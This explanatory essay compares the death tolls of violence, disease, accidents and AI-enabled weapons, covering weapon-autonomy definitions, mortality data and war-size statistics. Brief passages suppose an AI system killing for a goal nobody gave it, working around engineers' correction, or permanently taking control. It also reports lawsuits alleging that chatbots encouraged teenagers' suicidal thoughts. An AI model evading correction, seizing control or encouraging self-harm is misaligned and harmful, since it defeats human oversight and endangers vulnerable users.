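# How deadly human violence is compared with advanced technologies, including AI-enabled weapons

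## What lethality means and who or what does the killing

Murder, war and massacre kill several hundred thousand people a year, about one in every hundred deaths. Over the last century, states have built weapons that could kill more people in a day than violence kills in a year. Armies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help find and hit targets. Could AI-enabled weapons, or AI systems acting on their own, become deadlier than people already are?

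Whether human violence is deadlier than advanced technology depends on which of four things "deadlier" or "more lethal" means. The toll of a cause is the number of people it has killed in a stated period. Its rate is the share of the people exposed to it who die. Its capability is the number it could kill under stated ideal conditions, and its ceiling is the largest number it could plausibly kill in one event. Suppose that gunmen in a country hit 4,000 people with rifles last year, and that a virus escaped once from a laboratory there and infected ten. The rifles could have a higher toll even if the virus had a higher rate.

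| Sense | Rifles | Virus | Deadlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll (last year) | 1,000 deaths | 6 deaths | Rifles |
| Rate (deaths per person hit or infected) | 25% | 60% | Virus |
| Capability (one rifle or one vial, one hour) | 200 deaths | 0 deaths, since the disease takes days to kill | Rifles |
| Ceiling (worst plausible event) | 5,000 deaths | 2 million deaths | Virus |

The rankings also depend on the time period and the population counted. Over a year instead of an hour, the virus has the greater capability. Dividing deaths by everyone in the country instead of everyone hit lowers the rifle's rate from one in four to a tiny fraction. Capability and ceiling can also differ enormously for the same weapon. An army's stock of cartridges could in theory kill a whole continent, but soldiers would have to fire each round at someone who stood still.

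US military writing is little help in choosing among these senses. Hinck, Hinck and colleagues (2025) reviewed US doctrine in *On Lethality* and found the word used throughout without an agreed definition. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms uses "lethal" or "lethality" 16 times and defines neither. The Army uses lethality to mean a capacity to destroy, while the Marine Corps scores individual marines' lethality on attributes such as speed and precision. Trevor Dupuy's 1964 index estimated how many people a weapon could kill in an hour, but he later included disabling equipment as well. So when US strategists called in 2018 for a "more lethal force" with the help of AI, they mostly meant capability, and partly the destruction of equipment. In this sense, a missile that reliably destroys empty radar trucks makes a force more lethal even though it kills nobody.

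### Four ways to attribute a death

Deaths from human violence and deaths from technology overlap, because nearly every violent death involves a tool. If a man shoots his neighbour, the death counts as both human violence and a firearm death. It makes more sense to compare deaths by how much of the killing a person decided.

Often a person picks the victim and kills with a tool, but a person may instead launch a system that selects the target. An AI system might also kill in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it. Technology can also kill by accident, as when a boiler explodes or a car's brakes fail.

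Deaths caused by a weapon that selects its own target are hard to attribute. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. But according to the ICRC's web introduction to the paper, the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Both statements are true, because a person decides to attack and a machine process determines whom or what the attack hits. These deaths belong in the toll of human violence, but they must be identifiable to show whether automation raises that toll.

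No mass killing on record came from an AI system pursuing a goal of its own. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, goes further and states that machines that act of their own accord do not yet exist and that all of today's weapons are tools wielded by operators. However, the entry is referring to machines with something like moral agency. A system would not need moral agency to kill for a goal nobody gave it, only the means to do harm and an objective different from the one its makers intended.

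To an observer, an accident can look like the act of a system with a goal of its own. A drone that attacks a tractor because it mistook it for a rocket launcher has failed at the task its users set, and the US military calls this an "unintended engagement". Engineers who find the fault can usually correct it. The distinction matters because a system with its own goal might work around the correction.

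### Autonomous weapons and AI-enabled weapons

The US Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by what the operator does. Someone at a distance actively controls a remotely operated platform. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The Department calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if an operator watches and can call off the attack. Supervision may do little when the weapon acts quickly. *Warfare* cites the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as systems that may allow human control but react far faster than any person monitoring them.

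Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it means to "select" a target. For the Department, an operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected a target, but if the operator picks only a model of tank and leaves the weapon to find some, the weapon is autonomous. Diplomats have drawn much the same distinction. Government experts have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the definition in their December 2025 draft covers a system even if a human sets the parameters of the target (CCW GGE, 2025). In a UN transcript from September 2026, the chair confirms that a system which picks objects within a class of targets is still covered. The law is less settled than the definition. In November 2026 governments gave the experts two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding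 treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Other definitions of autonomous weapons are much wider or much narrower, and the choice of definition can determine the death toll. The ICRC treats landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a sensor sets them off without human intervention. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive. In 2017, Britain's defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened the wording. Germany has gone as far as requiring self-awareness, which the AI researcher Stuart Russell told Scientific American would mean a weapon that wakes up one morning and decides to attack Russia by itself. Autonomous weapons have been killing people for generations if mines count, but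 they have killed nobody, and may never do so, if self-awareness is required.

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) object to strict definitions partly because a definition should not guarantee in advance that no such weapons exist. They also find the usual definition too broad, since both a missile-carrying drone and a chatbot that posts propaganda could fit it. They would rather state, for each weapon, which functions are autonomous and to what degree.

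An AI-enabled weapon is one in which AI helps to find, choose or hit a target, whether or not a person makes the final choice. This is separate from whether the weapon is autonomous. A mine is autonomous in the sense that no person chooses its victim, but it uses no AI. Software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets to an officer may rely heavily on AI, but the ICRC does not class it as an autonomous weapon because a person makes the decision.

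Attribution is most open to argument when software proposes the targets. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI warns that people may rely too heavily on the output of such systems. On paper, an officer who approves a long list of names at a few seconds each has selected every target. The Pentagon says its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

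### Five examples, from the machete to the pathogen

A machete is the easy case. The killer sees the victim, chooses the victim and does the killing by hand.

When an ordinary artillery shell kills someone, a person has killed with a tool, even though the gun crew may never see who dies. People killed without knowing their victims long before autonomous weapons existed, and with an ordinary shell a person has at least chosen the place and time. Shells that release sensor-fused munitions are different because the munitions search for vehicles as they fall. The ICRC lists such munitions among the autonomous weapons already in use.

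The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed and decides what to hit. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the drone may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to its human operator. Distance alone therefore does not change who makes that decision.

Some drones, including models used in Ukraine, steer themselves in the last seconds. The pilot clicks on a target while the video link still works, and the drone keeps flying at it after jamming cuts the connection. The Kyiv Independent compares the software to the focus tracking in a good camera. The weapon is AI-enabled, but a person has picked the target, so the Department of Defense would call it semi-autonomous. The ICRC likewise does not regard "locking on" to a pre-defined target as enough to make a weapon autonomous. Weapons that lock on after launch are harder to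 classify. The Department still calls them semi-autonomous if operators use them in a way that makes it likely that only the intended targets are in view when the seeker switches on. A critic could fairly say that the weapon selects the target whenever something else drives into view. There are also claims of drones that attack without a pilot choosing the target. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, repeats one from a Ukrainian drone entrepreneur, with the caution "if accurate".

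A released pathogen is the hardest case to classify under this scheme. Its category depends entirely on how the outbreak began, which investigators may never establish. If someone releases it on purpose, a person has killed with a tool, even if an AI system gave advice. If it leaks from a laboratory, the deaths are accidental. If an AI system arranged the release for a goal nobody gave it, the deaths would count as killing by AI. The pathogen has no sensor or target profile, so it is not an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions above, yet nobody chooses the victims after the first infections.

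Design is a poor guide to what kills people. Lundgren and Wood observe that a household hammer can be lethal or harmless depending on its use, and that high explosive may kill nobody if soldiers direct it only at objects. They argue that an insurgent who rams a self-driving car into a gate is using it as an autonomous weapon, but that the car has not become one. They make the same complaint about the UN experts' 2026 definition, which covers systems capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. An interceptor built to destroy missiles can cause loss of life when debris falls on a town. A comparison of death tolls should go by use, and so include people killed with hammers and cars. Design matters more for capability, because engineers build weapons to kill or destroy under particular conditions.

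### Direct deaths, indirect deaths and the largest events

Weapons cause the direct deaths in a war, and the hunger, disease and loss of medical care that follow cause the indirect ones. If a hospital is shelled, a patient killed in the shelling is a direct death, and a diabetic who dies a month later because the hospital had the only insulin in the district is an indirect one.

Researchers can sometimes count direct deaths individually from bodies, records and witnesses, but they usually have to estimate indirect deaths by subtraction. Suppose a district had 8,000 deaths a year before a war and 14,000 in a year of war, an excess of 6,000. If investigators trace 2,000 of those to weapons, the remaining 4,000 are counted as indirect. This estimate assumes that 8,000 people would have died that year without the war. If 9,000 would have died anyway, say because of a bad influenza season, the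 number of indirect deaths would be 3,000, even though the recorded deaths were the same.

Whether a count includes indirect deaths can change how weapons compare. A drone that destroys an electrical substation may kill nobody directly, but people who depend on electric oxygen machines may die over the next few days. Comparing only the direct deaths from drones with the direct and indirect deaths from a whole war would make drones look less deadly than they are.

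Catastrophe and extinction are the useful terms for the worst events. A catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, although some authors set the threshold elsewhere. With a little over eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths. All causes of death now kill roughly 300 million people in five years, so a catastrophe would have to kill more than twice as many as everything else combined.

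Extinction is the death of every human being. Whatever caused it would have to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and at polar stations, as well as any survivors who hid or adapted. A weapon able to kill eight billion people under ideal conditions could therefore fall well short of causing extinction in practice. "Existential catastrophe" is a wider term that covers any permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. If AI systems permanently took control without killing anyone, many writers would call that an existential catastrophe.

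## Yearly deaths from violence compared with disease and accidents

Most people die of disease, and violence causes a small share of deaths even in a bad year. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) estimates that 60.0 million people died in 2023. GBD stands for Global Burden of Disease, a long-running study that estimates how many people worldwide die of each cause.

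The main source for homicide is the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which put the toll at 458,000 in 2021. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden counts deaths from three kinds of organised violence: state-based conflict, in which a government fights on at least one side; non-state conflict, in which none does; and one-sided violence, which targets civilians (Bartlett, 2026, *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*). Uppsala University's announcement of the program's newest figures, *UCDP*, gives a total of 244,600 deaths for 2025. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) analyses the same data each year, and *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts state-based deaths at about 153,000. The figures below for heart disease, suicide and traffic deaths come from the World Health Organization (WHO), the last from *Road deaths fall by 21%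 globally but stronger action is needed* (2026).

| Cause | Deaths in a year | Year | Share of 60.0 million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 60.0 million | 2023 | 100% | GBD collaborators |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 9.1 million | 2021 | 15% | WHO |
| Pneumonia and other lower respiratory infections | 2.5 million | 2023 | 4.2% | GBD collaborators |
| Road crashes | 1.16 million | 2025 | 1.9% | WHO |
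| Tuberculosis | 1.01 million | 2023 | 1.7% | GBD collaborators |
| HIV/AIDS | 833,000 | 2023 | 1.4% | GBD collaborators |
| Suicide | 727,000 | 2021 | 1.2% | WHO |
| Homicide | 458,000 | 2021 | 0.8% | UNODC |
| Organised violence | 244,600 | 2025 | 0.4% | Uppsala University |
| – state-based | about 153,000 | 2025 | 0.3% | Rustad |
| – one-sided | 76,500 | 2025 | 0.1% | Uppsala University |
| – non-state | 14,500 | 2025 | 0.02% | Uppsala University |

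Homicide and organised violence together cause about 703,000 deaths, or 1.2% of the total. But these figures come from different years, and UNODC describes 2021 as exceptionally lethal. UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives a homicide rate of 5.1 per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015. For a world population of about 8.16 billion, that is 416,000 homicides. A cruder calculation for 2025 gives nearly the same number. According to Daily Sabah's *Global femicide crisis persists as 47,000 women killed in 2025*, UN agencies estimated that homicide killed 78,000 women and girls that year, about 19% of all victims, which implies a total of about 410,000. With that total, violence accounts for 1.1% of deaths. Suicide alone kills more people than homicide and organised violence together.

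The sum also counts some victims twice. UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026), the guide to its database, classes terrorist killings as homicides, and UCDP may record the same deaths as one-sided violence. Killings by Mexican drug cartels can appear both as gang homicides and as deaths in non-state conflict. Removing the overlap would not change the total much. Even if the homicide figure already included every one-sided and non-state death, the total would be about 563,000, or 0.9% of all deaths.

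In a count of deaths, a man shot at 25 counts the same as a man who dies of a stroke at 85. The GBD study therefore also estimates years of life lost, multiplying the deaths at each age by the standard life expectancy at that age. People who died in 2023 lost about 30 years each on average. If victims of violence lost 60 years each, their 655,000 deaths would account for 39 million lost years, or about 2.2% of the total. That would be twice violence's share of deaths in the table, but still far below disease's share of lost years.

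Homicide rates vary widely by region. Latin America and the Caribbean had 19.3 homicides per 100,000 people in 2024, while Eastern and South-Eastern Asia had 0.9. UNODC estimates that killers used firearms in 75% of homicides in the Americas in 2021, compared with 18% in Asia and 17% in Europe.

### Why the counts disagree

All of the global totals are estimates rather than direct counts. The GBD collaborators start with 55,761 data sources, including death certificates, police records and "verbal autopsies", in which interviewers ask relatives how someone died. They reassign deaths with vague or implausible recorded causes and scale up counts from incomplete death registers. Then they test many statistical models on data not used to build them, and combine the results. This produces an estimate for every country, including any that reported no data.

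UNODC counts a death as intentional homicide if one person killed another, meant to kill or seriously injure, and acted unlawfully. The third condition excludes lawful killing in war. Governments report national totals to UNODC, but many records have gaps. If a country has reported only one figure since 2000, UNODC applies that year's rate to every other year. Suppose a country of 20 million people reported 2,000 homicides in 2012 and has reported no other figure since 2000. If it now has 30 million people, this year's global total will include 3,000 homicides there, whatever the actual number. If a country has never reported, UNODC generally uses the regional rate.

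Changes in reporting can also look like changes in violence. The estimated number of women killed by partners or relatives fell from 50,000 in 2024 to 47,000 in 2025, but the UN agencies attributed much of the fall to better data.

UCDP has a harder task, because armies hide their losses and reporters often cannot reach the fighting. Its researchers count deaths using open sources, including social media. News of a battle or massacre may arrive long after the year's figures are published, so later totals can be much higher. In *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims*, Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025) estimated almost 160,000 deaths for 2024. A year later, that estimate had risen to 187,000. Davies and colleagues also warned that it is often unclear which of the dead were civilians, especially when gangs fight or when armies shell and bomb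 cities.

The figure for 2022 rose even more. *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* (Davies, Pettersson and Öberg, 2023) gave 237,000 deaths, but *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues, 2024) gave 310,000. Between the two papers, UNODC announced that homicide had killed twice as many people as conflict in 2022. Even the 458,000 homicides in 2021, an exceptional year, would be only about one and a half times the revised conflict toll. If the figure for 2025 rises by as much as the 2024 or 2022 figure did, it will end up between 286,000 and 320,000.

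Summaries of the same data can also differ. The abstract of Rustad's paper on PRIO's website gives more than 255,000 deaths for 2025, while the executive summary gives 245,000. The three categories add up to 244,000, so the lower figure is almost certainly right. The executive summary also labels all 245,000 deaths "battle-related", but that term fits only the state-based and non-state deaths. Nearly a third of the people killed were civilians whom armed groups or governments killed deliberately.

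Two counts of civilian deaths moved in opposite directions in 2025. The UN human rights office documented 37,163 civilian deaths in armed conflict, 23% fewer than in 2024. UCDP's count of one-sided killings rose from 14,200 to 76,500, mainly because of the massacre at El Fasher in Sudan. The UN figure should be larger, since it also includes civilians killed by shelling and crossfire, but it reaches only about 50,000 even with another 13,165 victims whose status the office could not determine. The office counts only deaths it can document, so its figure is better read as a minimum.

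Counts of peacetime deaths are uncertain too. HealthDay (2026) reports a Global Burden of Disease estimate of 1.34 million road deaths in 2023, while WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) gives about 1.19 million a year. The difference of about 150,000 is close to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's count of deaths in state-based conflict in 2025.

### Indirect deaths in the Congo war

UCDP's totals leave out most indirect deaths. This omission can be large, and the best-known example is the war that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, surveyed thousands of households about deaths and estimated that the war caused 5.4 million excess deaths between August 1998 and April 2007. Violence caused fewer than one in ten of them. Most of the others came from malaria, diarrhoea, pneumonia and malnutrition among people who had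 fled their homes or lost access to clinics.

Much of that total depends on the assumed baseline death rate. The committee assumed that about 1.5 people in every 1,000 would have died each month without the war, roughly the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The Human Security Report Project, a research group in Canada, argued that 2.0 was more realistic because Congo was poorer than average before the war. The difference amounts to about two million deaths over six years in a country of 55 million, so the higher baseline reduced the estimate for the last six years of the period from 2.8 million to about 0.9 million. Indirect deaths probably still far outnumbered direct ones, but nobody knows by how much.

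The Geneva Declaration on Armed Violence and Development, a diplomatic initiative, suggested in 2008 that four indirect deaths for each direct one was a reasonable average for recent conflicts. At that ratio, the organised violence of 2025 would eventually kill about 1.2 million people, roughly as many as die in traffic each year. The ratio is a weak guide to any single war, because a country with working hospitals and food supplies loses far fewer people indirectly. The indirect deaths would not raise the world total of 60 million, because GBD already counts them, mostly as deaths from disease.

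### The largest wars, famines and pandemics

The annual figures are a poor guide to how many people violence or disease can kill at worst. The next table gives broad ranges from historians and epidemiologists for the death tolls of some of the deadliest events on record.

| Event | Deaths | Share of the world's people at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 (Europe only) | 25–50 million | 6–12% |
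| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15–20 million | about 1% |
| Influenza pandemic, 1918–1920 | 17–50 million, possibly 100 million | 1–3%, possibly more than 5% |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 60–85 million | 3–4% |
| Chinese famine, 1959–1961 | 15–45 million | 0.5–1.5% |
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | 15–18 million | 0.2% |

Human decisions have caused deaths on the same scale as the worst modern pandemics. The Second World War probably killed more people than the 1918 influenza did, though its toll includes millions who starved or died of disease. It also includes the roughly six million Jews whom Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered. The war killed about as many people in six years as all causes together now kill in a little over a year. War deaths are so much higher during such a war than in an ordinary year that an average describes neither.

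Famine deaths are harder to classify as human killing. In China, officials reported harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain that villagers needed to survive. In the Soviet famine of 1932–1933, which killed between five and nine million people, the government seized grain and stopped starving peasants from leaving. Officials' decisions caused these deaths, but in most cases the officials did not pick the victims or use a weapon. Counting famine deaths as killings adds tens of millions to the twentieth century's toll from violence.

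Of these events, only the Black Death may have killed a tenth of humanity, but it took about seven years, longer than the five-year limit used here to define a catastrophe. Its toll is also the least certain, because medieval records are patchy and deaths in Asia and North Africa would have to be added to those in Europe. Deaths from the 1918 influenza are not much easier to count. Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the Accounts*, estimated 50 million and thought the real number might be twice as high. Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018), in *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, estimated only 17.4 million.

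Governments reported fewer than six million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, but WHO estimated about 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (COVID-19 Excess Mortality Collaborators, 2022) estimates 18.2 million for the same two years. Either estimate far exceeds the direct deaths that UCDP has recorded in any year since 1989. COVID-19 was the world's leading cause of death in 2021 in the age-adjusted GBD rankings, but it had dropped to 20th by 2023.

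### Deaths from technology without intent

Most deaths from technology come from everyday use. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, or about 3,200 a day. At that pace, they kill as many people in 13 to 17 years as the First World War did. The death rate has fallen by 21% since 2011, even though more than a billion additional motor vehicles have come onto the roads.

The best-known industrial disasters are small by comparison. In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and spread through the city while people slept. The state government eventually confirmed 3,787 deaths, slightly more than the number of people who now die in traffic worldwide each day. Campaigners put the toll above 20,000, including people who died of their injuries years later.

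The Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. Later cancers account for nearly all of the disputed toll, and doctors cannot tell which cancers the accident caused. The Chernobyl Forum, a UN-backed group of experts, projected in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Other estimates cover all of Europe and run to tens of thousands. They are based on the assumption that even tiny doses slightly raise the risk of cancer, and they multiply that risk by hundreds of millions of people.

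The collapse of China's Banqiao dam was probably deadlier than either. It failed along with dozens of other dams when a typhoon stalled over central China in August 1975. Chinese authorities later put the death toll at about 26,000, while estimates that include deaths from hunger and disease after the flood reach 170,000 or more. Even the higher figure is less than the number of people who now die on the world's roads in two months.

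### Civilian deaths linked to AI systems

Outside war, the deaths with the clearest link to AI involve cars. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It had no way to treat someone outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

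Even so, the board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone, and said Uber's poor safety procedures contributed. The software's part in the death is well established, but the death was an accident.

Driver-assistance systems leave a person in charge, so the cause of a crash is harder to determine. In 2024 the US road safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system by drivers apparently played a part. This makes Autopilot a contributing factor, but it doesn't show that a careful driver without it would have avoided each crash. For comparison, traffic worldwide kills 13 people about every six minutes.

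The evidence on chatbots consists largely of allegations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida alleged that a companion chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into a harmful relationship before he died by suicide in 2024. A judge allowed most of the case to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, but neither the ruling nor the settlement established that the chatbot caused his death. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old in California alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts before his death in 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help. Chat logs can be used to check what a system wrote to someone in danger, but not to determine whether that person would have lived without it.

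Counting such cases would not show whether chatbots affect the suicide rate, either. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of humanity. At the world's average suicide rate, more than 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A small harmful or protective effect could go unnoticed among those deaths. To find one, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and do not use chatbots.

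The evidence that automated driving prevents injuries is better. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compared the crash rates of driverless taxis in four US cities with those of human drivers in the same places. The taxis' rate was 85% lower for crashes with a serious injury or death, and 92% lower for crashes that injured pedestrians. The main researchers worked for Waymo, which runs the taxis, although the comparison used public crash data.

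The study covered too few miles to show whether the taxis save lives. AP (2026) gives an official estimate of about 36,600 road deaths in the United States in 2025. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so there are about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Average human drivers would be expected to have less than one fatal crash over the study's 56.7 million miles, so a record of zero would prove little. Driverless cars would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death before statisticians could be 95% confident that their death rate was below the human one.

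If automated driving eventually prevented a quarter of the world's road deaths, it would save about 290,000 lives a year, more than organised violence took in 2025. That is a long way off, because driverless taxis in cities like Phoenix don't reach most of the places where people die on the roads. According to WHO, 92% of road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, and more than half of the victims are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

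## How the sizes of wars are distributed

Most wars are small, and a few account for most war deaths. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) uses the Correlates of War database to count 40.2 million deaths in 662 wars between 1816 and 2007. The Second World War caused 16.6 million of them, or about two in five. Wars killed an average of 209,000 people a year over the whole period, or 123,000 without the Second World War. These figures cover only battle deaths, mostly of soldiers, so they leave out most of the people who died in the Second World War.

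Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the total. Human height is not distributed this way, since no adult is ten times as tall as another. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans whose heights vary as much as the sizes of wars do, but with the same average as now. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Measuring only a few hundred of these people would give a badly wrong estimate of the average.

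### The power law

In the 1940s, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars break out at random, at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). Clauset tested both hypotheses on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and could not reject either.

In a power law, the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^−α. The exponent α sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. Clauset's best estimate is 1.53, give or take 0.07, for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. He used an algorithm to choose that threshold, and statisticians at the University of Oslo point out that he could have used others. The power law fits the 44 wars below the threshold less well than the 51 at or above it.

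To find the chance that a war past the threshold reaches at least a given size, subtract one from the exponent:

chance of at least *x* deaths = (*x* ÷ 7,061)^−0.53

For a war at least ten times the size of the threshold, this gives 10^−0.53, or about 30%. The same ratio applies anywhere on the curve, so a war with at least a million deaths is about 30% as likely as one with at least 100,000. The last column below shows how the result changes if the exponent is 0.07 higher or lower.

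| Battle deaths | Chance that a war past the threshold gets this large | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 70,610 (ten times the threshold) | 30% | 25–35% |
| 1 million | 7% | 5–10% |
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 1.6% | 0.9–2.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.2% | 0.1–0.4% |

With 51 wars past the threshold, the curve predicts 0.8 wars as large as the Second World War, and there was one.

Because the exponent is below 2, the average size of a war never settles, however many wars are recorded. Suppose wars are sorted into bands, each covering sizes ten times larger than the band before. Each band has about 30% as many wars as the one below it, but each war kills about ten times as many people, so total deaths in the band are about three times as high. A longer record will therefore keep adding wars so much larger than nearly all earlier ones that the average jumps. If the exponent were above 2, each band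 would account for fewer deaths than the one below it, and the average would settle. This seems to be true of terrorist attacks, which have exponents of about 2.4 to 2.5 in earlier research that Chatterjee and Chakrabarti cite.

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's own exponents for war, from three databases, range from 1.54 to 1.64. Two of the databases apparently list a long war once for each year of fighting, since one has 1,957 entries for a few hundred wars. The exponents from those two therefore don't measure quite the same thing as Clauset's, but all the estimates are well below 2. Natural disasters have similar exponents, from about 1.5 to 1.8.

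The billion deaths in the last row of the table are 60 times the toll of the largest war in the record, and the record doesn't show whether the curve continues that far. Because the curve has no upper limit, it even gives a war with 20 billion deaths a chance of about one in 2,600. The curve also describes battle deaths, and a billion of those would require roughly ten times as many soldiers as all countries mobilised in the Second World War. A war that killed a billion people would kill mostly civilians, which is why estimates for nuclear war start from blast, fire and famine instead of this curve.

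### Whether the long peace could be luck

States have fought fewer large wars with each other since 1945 than in the decades before, a pattern historians call the long peace. Clauset defines a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten of these broke out between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, compared with five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

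A heavy-tailed process can produce long quiet stretches by chance, so this one may not mean that anything has improved. Clauset simulated many alternative histories to find out how often such stretches occur. He kept the years in which the 95 wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, so that nothing about war changed over time. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a match for the violence of 1914 to 1939, so even that period was not especially unusual.

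The simulations also give a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. A rough check gives a similar figure of 37%. A new war between states begins every 1.91 years on average, so a century has about 52, of which about 28 pass the threshold, and the check assumes each of those has a 1.6% chance of growing that large. Clauset's figure is probably higher because he averaged over many fitted curves, some with heavier tails than an exponent of 1.53 implies.

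The danger may still have fallen. With only 95 wars, the test could easily miss a real improvement, and Clauset says that his results rule out only a dramatic one. He estimates that the pattern of 1940 to 2003 would have to last about another hundred years to become statistically convincing. With no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and the war in Ukraine has since passed 26,625 battle deaths many times over.

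The assumption of random timing is less secure than the power law. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (2023) reports that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 also follow a power law. If so, bursts of conflict and long lulls are more common than they would be at a constant rate, and a long lull is even weaker evidence that the world has become more peaceful.

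### Two thousand years of wars

Two centuries is a short record for events this rare. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected 565 conflicts going back to the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They included civilian deaths, civil wars and some of the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. The tail of their distribution is nearly as heavy as Clauset's, equivalent to an exponent of about 1.67, so the average again appears to be infinite.

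But it cannot really be infinite, because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. If *H* is the world's population (7.2 billion in 2015), *L* is the smallest conflict they include and *Y* is a death toll, they replace *Y* with

*L* − *H* × log((*H* − *Y*) ÷ (*H* − *L*))

This barely changes the recorded sizes of wars, but it pushes sizes near the limit towards infinity. A toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million, while 3.6 billion becomes 5 billion and 7.1 billion becomes about 31 billion. They fit a heavy-tailed curve to the stretched numbers, convert it back to the real scale and calculate its average. They call this average the shadow mean because it allows for conflicts larger than any so far.

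For this step they also scaled past death tolls to the 2015 population. Among conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on that scale, the recorded average is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. The shadow mean stays close to 40 million if the limit rises to 9 billion people. However, this estimate assumes that the curve holds up to billions of deaths, where there are no observations. Relative to population, the deadliest conflict in their data was China's Three Kingdoms period, which killed about 19% of humanity. Those deaths were spread over several decades, too long to count as a catastrophe in the sense used here.

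Many of the old death tolls are also little better than guesses. The usual figure for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million, based partly on tax censuses that recorded far fewer people afterwards. But those censuses may have missed survivors because the rebellion had killed or driven off census-takers, and Cirillo and Taleb say that the true toll could be ten times smaller. They reran the analysis 100,000 times with up to a tenth of the larger conflicts removed at random, and the tail remained about as heavy in more than 99% of the runs. This is reassuring about random errors, but less so about errors that affect a whole period, such as historians' habit of merging a century of Mongol campaigns into one enormous war.

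They found that conflicts with at least five million deaths have begun 93 years apart on average, and that individual gaps typically differ from that average by more than a century. Several decades without one are therefore very weak evidence that such wars have become less likely.

### The dispute over the decline of war

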